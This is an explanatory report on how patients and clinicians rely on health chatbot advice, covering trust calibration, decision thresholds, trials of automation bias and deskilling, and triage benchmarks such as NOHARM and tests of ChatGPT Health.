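Suppose Ruth had written down her own answer before seeing the chatbot's answer to each of the 100 questions. On the 90 that the chatbot got right, she already agreed with it 60 times and switched to its answer on 20 of the other 30, so her RAIR is 20/30, or 67 percent. On the 10 that it got wrong, she was right at first 8 times and kept her answer 6 of those times, so her RSR is 6/8, or 75 percent. On the other 2, she had already chosen the same wrong answer as the chatbot. She therefore accepted four wrong answers, but switched from a right answer in only two of those cases.

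The advice raised Ruth's score from 68 correct decisions to 86, but she would have reached 90 by copying the chatbot. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes a more demanding benchmark, the best result achievable by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation. If Ruth knew which topics she judged better than the chatbot, she might score above 90.

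Leaving out cases of agreement makes sense when measuring how far advice changes minds, but in medicine it can also leave out serious harm. Yarza Navarro-Schär, in *When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, describes a lawsuit by a Florida pastor who alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his decision to stay at home. He was later admitted to intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism. If his account is right, he and the chatbot were both wrong from the start, so neither RAIR nor RSR would count the case. Without the chatbot's agreement, he might have listened to the people urging him to go to hospital.

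Asking participants for a first decision can also change how much they rely on the advice. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied on an AI's recommendation less when they had to commit to their own judgement before seeing it. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a decision before seeing the advice. These studies may therefore understate over-reliance among people at home, who often ask a chatbot because they have no view of their own.

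All these measures work best when an answer is either right or wrong and the person accepts or rejects it. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly explored how to measure reliance on generative AI, whose output often has no single correct version. For example, a chatbot's statements about supplements for tiredness may all be true, but a patient who believes them may still rely on the reply too much by assuming that it covers every likely cause.

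Karraz and Shahin propose the term "AI omission trust" for a similar problem among clinicians, who may treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient is safe. They imagine a system that detects 95 percent of lung nodules on chest X-rays. A hospital could make radiologists record their own opinion whenever the system flags a nodule, but that rule would not help with the 5 percent the system misses. Omission trust is plausible but untested. To test it, researchers would have to count the cases in which the system should have raised an alarm but did not.

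### When acting on an answer is rational

Even a perfectly calibrated person needs to know how much is at stake before deciding whether to act. Suppose that acting on an answer brings a benefit b if the answer is right and a cost c if it is wrong, and that not acting brings no gain or loss. If p is the probability that the answer is right, acting has an expected value of

pb − (1 − p)c

This is greater than zero only if

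p > c / (b + c)

If the harm c from acting on a wrong answer equals the benefit b from acting on a right one, the threshold is 1/2. An answer with a 90 percent chance of being right is well above that, and acting on it is worth 0.9b − 0.1b = 0.8b on average. If c is 19 times b, the threshold rises to 95 percent, and acting on the same answer is worth 0.9b − 0.1 × 19b = −b on average. Acting on it breaks even when c is nine times b.

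The three users fare very differently under the two sets of stakes. Ines cannot tell the answers apart, so she should accept all of them under one set and none under the other.

| | Omar | Ruth | Ines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 90 | 80 | 90 or 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 | 4 | 10 or 0 |
| Total value if c = b | 80b | 76b | 80b |
| Total value if c = 19b | −100b | 4b | 0 |

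Ruth's caution leaves her slightly worse off when errors do little harm. At high stakes, nobody should follow the chatbot blindly, but her caution makes it just worth using, because 80 of the 84 answers she accepts are right (95.2 percent), slightly above the threshold. Ines does better than Omar at high stakes because she knows how often the chatbot fails, even though she doesn't know which answers are wrong.

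The threshold depends on what the chatbot advises as well as on how reliable it is. "That chest pain is only heartburn" has a high threshold, because a mistake could be fatal and a correct answer saves little more than a trip to hospital. The threshold for "Go to hospital now" is low. For the traveller with the sore calf, following that advice could have been rational even if the chatbot got such questions right only one time in five. At p = 0.2, acting is worthwhile if the benefit of treating a clot is more than four times the harm of a wasted trip, and most people would put it far higher.

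The assumption that nothing happens to people who don't act is often false in medicine. If not acting causes harm d, the threshold falls to (c − d)/(b + c). With c at 19b and d at 2b, it drops from 95 to 85 percent, and the 90 percent answer passes. This is one reason a person with no doctor may reasonably act on advice that someone with a doctor should check first. The person with a doctor can phone instead of acting, which is a much smaller burden than leaving an illness untreated.

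Patients may also misjudge c. Someone who doesn't know that a sore calf can be a sign of a blood clot will think that a wrong "it's just a strain" would lead to only a few days of discomfort. Even if they estimated the chatbot's accuracy perfectly, they would still act on answers they should have checked.

### Why surveys do not measure calibration

Questionnaires record what people feel about a system or intend to do with it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' answers on a scale of trust and reliance with their decisions in an experiment. People who reported relying on the AI more were more likely to follow its recommendation, but the correlation was moderate (0.425), with self-reports accounting for about 18 percent of the variation in agreement with the advice. Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would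 not measure calibration, because a user who always follows the chatbot would truthfully report doing so whether it was right every time or half the time.

Users can prefer a chatbot even when their trust in it is poorly calibrated. Wadhwa and colleagues showed 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India, mock-ups of four health chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. The workers preferred the chatbot that told stories about fellow health workers in 53 of its 61 comparisons, and the one that spoke for the health department in only 11. On routine questions with clear answers, they said they would follow 75 percent of the storytelling chatbot's right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones, for a calibrated trust score of −15 points. For the health department chatbot, the figures were 90.5 and 9.1 percent, for a score of 81.

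These percentages are rough because the workers made only 244 judgements across four voices, two levels of difficulty, and right and wrong answers, or about 15 for each combination. Wadhwa and colleagues call the measure behavioural, but participants only said whether they would follow the advice, and no patient's care depended on it. The study still shows that a developer could make people worse at catching errors by choosing the design they like best.

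Measuring willingness to use a chatbot has the same weakness. Use could grow because people have noticed that the chatbot improved, or because they trust it too easily and have missed a fault.

Even when it is based on real decisions, an overall score for appropriate reliance can rise just because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right, which is how Omar scored higher than Ruth. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding written explanations to AI advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be due to chance, so the explanations had not made them measurably better at telling good advice from bad.

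To test calibration, researchers need a set of answers whose accuracy they know, including enough wrong ones, and a record of how confident people were in each answer or what they did in response. A hospital could run such a test before giving staff a chatbot.

### Trust in a system that keeps changing

Most of this research treats the system as fixed. Araujo (2026), in *Unpacking the dynamics of generative AI use in our daily lives*, argues that this suits an operator using one tool for one goal, but not a person who asks the same chatbot for both facts and comfort. The quality of an answer can depend on the topic, the language, the wording of the question and the version of the model. Araujo asks whether anyone can assess trustworthiness for each type of use, or would have to assess every answer separately for every user.

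Requiring people to know the reliability of each individual answer would make calibration impossible, and it asks for more than they need. Nobody knows how reliable a doctor's next sentence will be either. It is enough to know how a system performs on a group of similar questions, as long as the group isn't too broad. "Health questions" is probably too broad, and "whether this painkiller is safe with that blood thinner" is about right.

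Araujo's framework has seven propositions about how people calibrate their trust in such systems. Two concern the user's stable traits, such as education and general trust in technology, and what the user has learned from earlier conversations. Two more concern the system's stable features, such as its name and whether it cites sources, and what it has learned about the user. The fifth covers the situation, which determines the risks and the kind of trustworthiness that matters. For example, accuracy matters most to someone looking for facts, while privacy and freedom from manipulation matter more to someone who is lonely. The sixth covers the wider environment of law, news coverage and company marketing. The seventh describes calibration as a process in which users keep adjusting their trust to the system's behavior.

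The framework mainly adds to Lee and See the idea that both sides adapt. Users learn to ask better questions while the system tailors its answers to them, so the same app may be more reliable for one person than for another. Araujo presents the framework as a first step that needs testing, and does not estimate how much any of the factors matter. The last proposition also depends on feedback that patients often lack. Someone who follows bad advice about a cold gets better anyway, and may conclude that the advice was good.

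A change of model makes this worse, because trust that was calibrated can suddenly become wrong. Suppose a chatbot answers some kind of question correctly 90 percent of the time, and acting on a wrong answer does six times as much harm as acting on a right one does good. Acting on its answers is then rational if its accuracy is above 6/7, or about 86 percent. If b is the benefit of acting on a right answer, a user gains 0.3b per answer on average. If an update lowers the accuracy to 80 percent and she carries on as before, she loses 0.4b per answer on average. She is unlikely to notice soon. Even if she learned whether each of her next ten answers was right, she would have a 38 percent chance of finding no more than one error, which is the average she was used to.

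When a chatbot improves, its users can end up trusting it too little. Yarza Navarro-Schär notes that people often come to undertrust a system after seeing it make a mistake. Someone who caught a chatbot inventing a drug dose two years ago may now ignore a newer model under the same name when it correctly tells them to go to hospital. Published measurements of trust also go out of date as models improve. The participants who overestimated GPT-3.5 by 29 points might now underestimate its successors if their opinions have not changed, but Raees and Papangelis found that few researchers follow the same users over time.

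## How far patients and clinicians rely on chatbot advice

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran the largest trial so far of how members of the public use medical advice from chatbots, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. It involved 1,298 UK adults and ten medical scenarios (Flashman, *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, 2026). In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out with friends, and in another, a new mother is constantly exhausted and out of breath (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Participants had to say what was probably wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned some people to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and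 let the rest use any other method, which for most was a search engine.

The models did much better alone than when people consulted them. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that models given the full scenario named the condition 95 percent of the time and chose the right action a little over 56 percent of the time. People who consulted the same models named the condition less than 35 percent of the time and chose the right action about 44 percent of the time. People who used search engines named the condition more than 40 percent of the time, a statistically significant advantage over the chatbot users, who were also no better at deciding what to do.

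Adam Mahdi, the senior author, blames the interaction between users and models rather than gaps in the models' medical knowledge. That explanation fits the results on diagnosis, where people using a model scored about 60 percentage points lower than the model alone. It fits less well for the results on choosing what to do, where the gap was only about 12 points and the models alone were wrong more than 40% of the time, even when given the whole scenario.

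### Where the conversations failed

Participants often didn't know which details mattered and tended to give information a little at a time. Science News describes two people who consulted GPT-4o about the same emergency, a bleed around the brain. Both mentioned a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting medical help at once. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was possibly a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could have killed a real patient.

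Mahdi says nobody knows why the wording changed the answer so much, but the second person left out sudden onset, one of the main signs doctors use to tell this kind of bleed from a migraine. A doctor would have asked how quickly the pain came on. Someone without medical training may not know to mention this, so a chatbot that doesn't ask will miss some emergencies even if it has the medical knowledge to recognize them.

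Other conversations failed after the model had answered. The models often mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and users struggled to tell them apart. Some participants ignored a correct diagnosis, which is under-reliance. Resting in a dark room with a brain bleed would be over-reliance, so the trial contained both. A general warning to trust chatbots less might have protected the person with the "terrible headache", but it would have made things worse for those who had already dismissed good advice.

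These participants were acting out a scenario and were not ill. Real patients know their symptoms in more detail than a written scenario gives, but they may be frightened or in pain, so it is hard to say whether they would do better or worse.

### Trust in wrong answers

Bean and colleagues studied whole conversations, so they could not isolate how people react to a wrong answer. Shekar and colleagues (2025) isolated this reaction in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*. They asked 300 people without medical expertise to judge answers to health questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. The rest came from GPT-3, a much older language model, and physicians had sorted these into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid, trustworthy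 and complete as the doctors', and said they were about as likely to follow them.

The participants were not ill and did not have to act on the advice, so the experiment measured trust and intentions, not reliance. It does show that people could not detect low accuracy from the text. Newer models write more smoothly than GPT-3, so readers have even fewer cues that an answer is wrong.

Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, asked whether habitual use of AI makes people worse at noticing errors. They had GPT-4o rewrite hospital discharge instructions for five common conditions. Some versions kept the medical content intact, and in others the researchers changed critical details. Participants saw the original and the AI version side by side, rated their trust in the AI version on a five-point scale, and answered questions about how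 much they depended on generative AI, which the researchers call "learned dependency". The first experiment had 338 college students and three altered details per text. The second had 563 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and six altered details per text.

In the second experiment, participants trusted the correct versions only about 0.2 points more than the incorrect ones, although each incorrect version had six errors and was shown next to the original. Each extra point on the dependency scale was associated with about 0.82 points more trust in an incorrect version and 0.36 points more in a correct one. By these coefficients, someone 0.44 points above the average for dependency would trust both equally. The gap in trust also narrowed with dependency among the students, though in that experiment the trust and dependency questions overlapped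 so much that they may have measured the same thing.

Ahmed and colleagues could randomly assign the errors but not people's habits. People already inclined to trust AI may use it more, in which case dependency would be a result of trust and not its cause. The same pattern could also appear if some participants tend to agree with any statement, since they would score high on both dependency and trust whatever the text contains. This probably isn't the full explanation, because very few participants gave the same answer to every question. Following new users for a year would be a better test of whether the habit itself causes the harm.

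In other experiments, people trusted chatbots too little. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, reports that people said they were less likely to follow advice from a chatbot than from a physician. They also trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, when researchers described the physician as using AI for diagnosis. Similarly, participants in a study by Shekar and colleagues trusted accurate AI answers more when told that a doctor had given them. People seem to trust advice less when they think it comes from a machine, whether or not it is right. The review adds that this evidence is largely based on what people say they would do. Nobody has shown how often patients ignore correct advice from a chatbot.

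### Doctors who received flawed advice

Doctors have the training to catch a chatbot's wrong answers, and several trials have tested whether they do. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged, while the other half received recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

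Reviewers scored each doctor's diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group the doctor was in. Scores averaged 84.9 percent with unchanged advice and 73.3 percent with flawed advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors' first choice was also correct less often with flawed advice, by 18.3 percentage points after adjustment. If the entire drop in reasoning scores came from the three altered cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points.

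Every participant had been through the training, so the trial cannot show whether training helps, only that it did not fully protect these doctors from flawed advice. Qazi and colleagues also did not include a group without AI, so the doctors given flawed advice may have done better or worse than they would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did measure their performance without AI. Correct AI support greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

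Comparison with unaided doctors also matters because a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake anyway. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to measure this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened. The doctors could see its suggestions in some consultations, chosen at random. In the rest, the assistant still produced suggestions, but they were hidden from the doctor.

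When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8 percent of the time, compared with 38.8 percent for doctors who could not. So most of the agreement would probably have occurred without the assistant, perhaps because a case that misleads a model also tends to mislead a doctor. The remaining 17 points may reflect over-reliance or chance, since the difference was not statistically significant. Overall, doctors with the assistant included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6 percent of consultations, up from 62.3 percent without it. But the unaided doctors could not look anything up, as they could in practice, and one of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

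A newer trial suggests that the problem persists with more recent models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on tests and a rating, based on the judgement of three other language models, of how likely each recommendation was to be accurate. They scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, who must therefore have missed problems they could have caught with help. However, the ratings may not have made anyone more vigilant, since they also gave physicians new information about which recommendations were likely to be wrong.

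All of these trials used far more errors than doctors see in practice. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, half the advice given to the treatment group was wrong in some important way. Doctors might grow suspicious of a tool that fails so often, or might be less alert when errors are rare. The trials show that flawed advice lowers performance, but hospitals cannot use them to predict how many mistakes to expect.

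### Correct advice that doctors rejected

Doctors also lose accuracy by ignoring a model that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through six complex written cases using conventional resources, either alone or with GPT-4. Their median scores were 74 percent without the model and 76 percent with it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent, so a doctor who had copied its answers would have scored far higher.

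Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured rejected advice directly in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They had 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries answer 16 multiple-choice questions each, first alone and then after seeing a sourced answer from CORA, an assistant built on Llama 4 Scout. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. When the doctor was wrong at first and CORA was right, the doctor still didn't adopt the right answer in 61 of 171 cases (36 percent). When the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor gave up the right answer in 17 of 48 cases (35 percent).

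The two rates are almost equal, but under-reliance caused more wrong answers because CORA was usually right. The published counts imply that CORA was correct in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 percent, so these doctors would have scored about five points higher by copying it every time. The doctors were selective, though, and more often abandoned a right answer when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. They did so in 15 of 23 such cases, compared with 2 of 25 when no source seemed to support it.

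Sánchez concludes that AI improves clinicians' performance in detection tasks but not in open-ended diagnosis. The conclusion about diagnosis rests only on the trial by Goh and colleagues, and other trials suggest otherwise. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they consulted it before or after forming their own opinion. It also cites meta-analyses in which doctors did better on average with language models than without them, though publication bias may inflate the effect. In Everett's trial, however, doctors working with the AI did not reliably outperform the AI alone. Doctors now seem to benefit from these systems, but less than they could.

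### Loss of skill

Reliance could also harm patients when the system is switched off, if doctors lose skills they no longer practise. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. Sánchez reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland. In the three months before their clinics introduced the software, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies done without the software was 22.4 percent. The study did not randomise patients, so a change in which patients had unaided colonoscopies could explain some of the fall.

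Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no such loss of skill in Norway. They followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of procedures before the period and 27.2 percent after. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they were no better or worse than at the start.

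The studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian team did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easy to miss and might be where a loss of attention shows first. It found that the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.95 times the earlier odds, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.82 to 1.11. The Polish interval ran from 0.53 to 0.89, so a small loss of skill would fit both results.

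Neither study involved a chatbot. Spotting a polyp depends on attention, whereas a doctor who asks a language model for a diagnosis delegates part of the reasoning. That might erode skill faster, or the doctor might learn from the model's explanations. Sánchez found no direct evidence of skill loss outside colonoscopy.

### Who is more exposed

Reliance differs most clearly between groups with different levels of experience. Sánchez reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the last 40 suggestions wrong.

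| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Less experienced people also gain more from good advice. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial of 68 students, 77.5 percent of diagnoses were correct with a language model and 32.4 percent without. For one rare blood vessel disease, 85.3 percent of students with the model chose the right diagnosis, and none without it did. Those students had little knowledge to check the model against, so it helped them greatly, but a wrong answer would have been dangerous.

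Patients with low health literacy are probably vulnerable for the same reason, but the evidence is thin. None of the experiments on lay users described here compared people by health literacy. Ahmed and colleagues recorded education, and high-school graduates in their second experiment reported more trust than people with degrees, but there were only three of them. Older participants also trusted the AI slightly more, but the average age was 32 and only 32 of the 563 participants were over 40, so this is almost no evidence about people in their seventies.

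People without access to a doctor may be at greater risk from a chatbot's mistakes, even if they trust it no more than other people do, because nobody is there to catch those mistakes. This is a reasonable inference, but no trial has yet tested it. In the KFF poll, 42 percent of those who had asked AI about physical health did not follow up with a health professional. The poll did not establish how many of them needed to, or whether the advice was wrong.

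### Newer models and vigilance

The models in the Oxford trial were state of the art in late 2024, and models have improved greatly since. Even in the trial that Chanda and colleagues published in August 2026, doctors used an assistant running on an older model, Llama 4 Scout. On a separate set of recent case reports, the same assistant answered 62.2 percent of questions correctly with Llama 4 and 80.5 percent with GPT-5, which is itself no longer current. Percentages from these trials are therefore a poor guide to how often people receive wrong advice in late 2026.

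The findings about how people use chatbots may hold even as models improve, because a better model still depends on what users type, unless it asks good questions, and users can still ignore its advice. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports a more encouraging study of 98 real patients in Boston, who talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. But doctors monitored the conversations, and the study did not test what patients would have done on their own.

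Better models could also make people less careful. The number of wrong answers people accept is the number of errors multiplied by the share they fail to catch. In the earlier example, the chatbot gave 10 wrong answers in every 100, and Ruth accepted 4 of them. If its accuracy rises from 90 to 95 percent and she stops checking, she will accept all 5 errors, one more than before. At 98 percent, she will accept only 2, even without checking. Less vigilance can therefore cancel out a small gain in accuracy, but a large gain would still leave her better off unless the remaining errors are more dangerous.

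Karraz and Shahin predict that the more clinicians trust a system, the more readily they will assume nothing is wrong when it flags nothing. Sánchez reviews an eye-tracking study that comes close to testing this. Ten breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without the prompts and 39 percent with them. The study was small and included unusually many errors, but it suggests that people look less carefully when a system flags nothing. It did not compare systems of different accuracy, so it does not show whether vigilance falls as accuracy rises.

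The much larger Swedish MASAI trial, also reviewed by Sánchez, shows that the net effect of AI support can still be good. It randomised about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. If the AI had made radiologists careless enough to outweigh its benefits, more cancers should have surfaced between screening rounds. The rate of these cancers was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. Screening with AI also detected more cancers.

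None of the studies described here is a comparable trial of chatbots. The direct test would be to randomly assign people to either a more accurate or a less accurate chatbot, let them use it for some weeks, and then give both groups the same few wrong answers. Because screening programmes follow the same women over time, they can also count the cancers they missed. A developer whose users connect their medical records could, with their consent, similarly count the people its chatbot wrongly reassured.

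## How misplaced reliance leads to health harm

A chatbot's bad answer harms someone only if the user accepts it, then does something dangerous or delays care, and nobody catches the mistake in time. A developer therefore can't determine how many people were harmed just by counting those its chatbot wrongly reassured.

Suppose that 10,000 people with symptoms that need urgent care describe them to a chatbot. All the numbers in this example are invented.

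| Step | People | Share of the step before | What could lower the share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The chatbot gives false reassurance | 500 | 5% | A better model, or one that asks about danger signs |
| The user accepts it | 300 | 60% | Stated uncertainty, sources, a second opinion |
| The user delays care | 150 | 50% | Advice on when to stop waiting, affordable care nearby |
| The delay causes an injury | 30 | 20% | A relative, clinician or follow-up message that catches the problem in time |

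Of the 300 people who believe the chatbot, half see a doctor promptly anyway, perhaps because a spouse insists. Of the 150 who delay, 120 avoid injury because the illness progresses slowly or someone notices how ill they look.

The overall risk is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.003, or 30 in 10,000. Halving any one of the four shares would cut injuries to 15 in 10,000 if the others stayed the same. But the others could change, since people may check a more accurate chatbot less carefully.

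Safeguards at the second step work poorly against omissions because a link to a source cannot reveal a missing warning. Dangerous acts can also leave less time for rescue than delays do. For example, a person who takes too much of a medicine may be seriously ill within hours.

### Severe errors in NOHARM

The current version of *First, do NOHARM* measures the first step for questions that doctors ask. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, are based on questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists. The researchers listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take in these cases, such as ordering a urine test or starting an antibiotic. Three physicians from a panel of 29 rated each action on a scale from 1 (taking it could cause severe harm) to 9 (omitting it could cause severe harm). The benchmark counts an error as severe only if all three rated the potential harm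 as severe. The ratings cover medical harm to the patient and exclude cost.

One study tested 45 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical literature before they answer, and based its main results on the four tools and 20 recent models. A doctor who followed the advice exactly would have risked severely harming the patient in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. All the models did worse when the researchers changed details that should not have affected the advice.

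In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug but wanted to stay on it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and bringing in her oncologist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with a slower infusion and extra medication. This advice was an error of commission, but more than 80 percent of the severe errors were omissions.

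The automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. A doctor may take these steps without prompting, so the benchmark probably overstates the danger to patients whose doctors use the advice with judgement. A patient who reads a similar answer at home is less likely to supply the missing steps.

The researchers also ran a randomised study of 101 generalist doctors in the United States. Each doctor wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The doctors wrote better plans when they had access to AI, but still scored lower than many AI systems did alone. They often left out good suggestions that GPT-5.4 had made. If they had included all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote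 and the model's. So the doctors contributed things the model had missed, but they lost much of the possible gain by relying too little on the model.

### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

NOHARM uses doctors' questions, whereas Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested a product for patients two days after its January launch. They wrote 60 cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each, varying the patient's race, sex and obstacles to care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to the emergency department now. They instructed it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

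In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6 percent), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This widely reported figure covers only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the chatbot chose the emergency department in all 128 responses. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, told OPB (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026) that the chatbot got textbook emergencies right but struggled when there was an "element of time". In one asthma response, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

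Two other findings are weaker than they first appear. The advice shifted in 13.3 percent of borderline cases when friends or family offered reassurance, compared with 3.3 percent when they did not. Ramaswamy and colleagues stress that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but only 21 of 40 were, which is better evidence of unstable advice than of a lean towards false reassurance. They also report that a banner linking to a suicide crisis line appeared less reliably for patients at higher risk. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* shows that the banner appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17 percent) to patients who had a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20 percent) to those who did not. The gap is small, but both rates are alarmingly low. For one patient, the banner appeared every time until the researchers added normal lab results, after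 which it never appeared.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test of ChatGPT Health was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company also said the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real conversations would probably go no better, because patients leave out details that the written cases included. Their test allowed no conversation, so it cannot settle this disagreement.

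In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did not test ChatGPT Health, and they used only one version of each case. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer. Two language models converted free-text answers into letters.

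| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |

Every under-triaged answer behind the 50 percent figure had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no letter for "today", so the graders put these answers under 24 to 48 hours, which made the result look like a replication of the original. The format had the opposite effect in a separate asthma case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency letter in 25 attempts but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely.

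The figure of 51.6 percent is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies. It had missed one emergency in four on the single version of each case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues used. A physician who reviewed some answers for them did not think the asthma patient necessarily belonged in an emergency department. But one reviewer's disagreement does not overturn the judgment of the three physicians who set the original standard, which guidelines support.

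The retest doesn't show that free-text advice is safe either. About 60 percent of free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report, such as telling a diabetic patient to go to hospital if their blood sugar was above a certain level. A nurse on the phone would wait for the reading, but a patient at home may not own a meter or may stop reading before they reach the condition. The best test would let the models ask questions and receive scripted replies, but neither team did this.

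Results for newer models also vary by developer. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of its 50 responses to high-risk questions (8 percent), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16 percent) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22 percent). *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a tool made for clinicians, tended towards caution.

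### A case of bromide poisoning

These tests assess only the chatbot's answers, while *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) documents an injury to a patient. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

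Bromide was once a common ingredient in remedies for insomnia and anxiety, and too much of it can cause psychosis. The man's bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and his doctors held him involuntarily. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable two weeks after he left.

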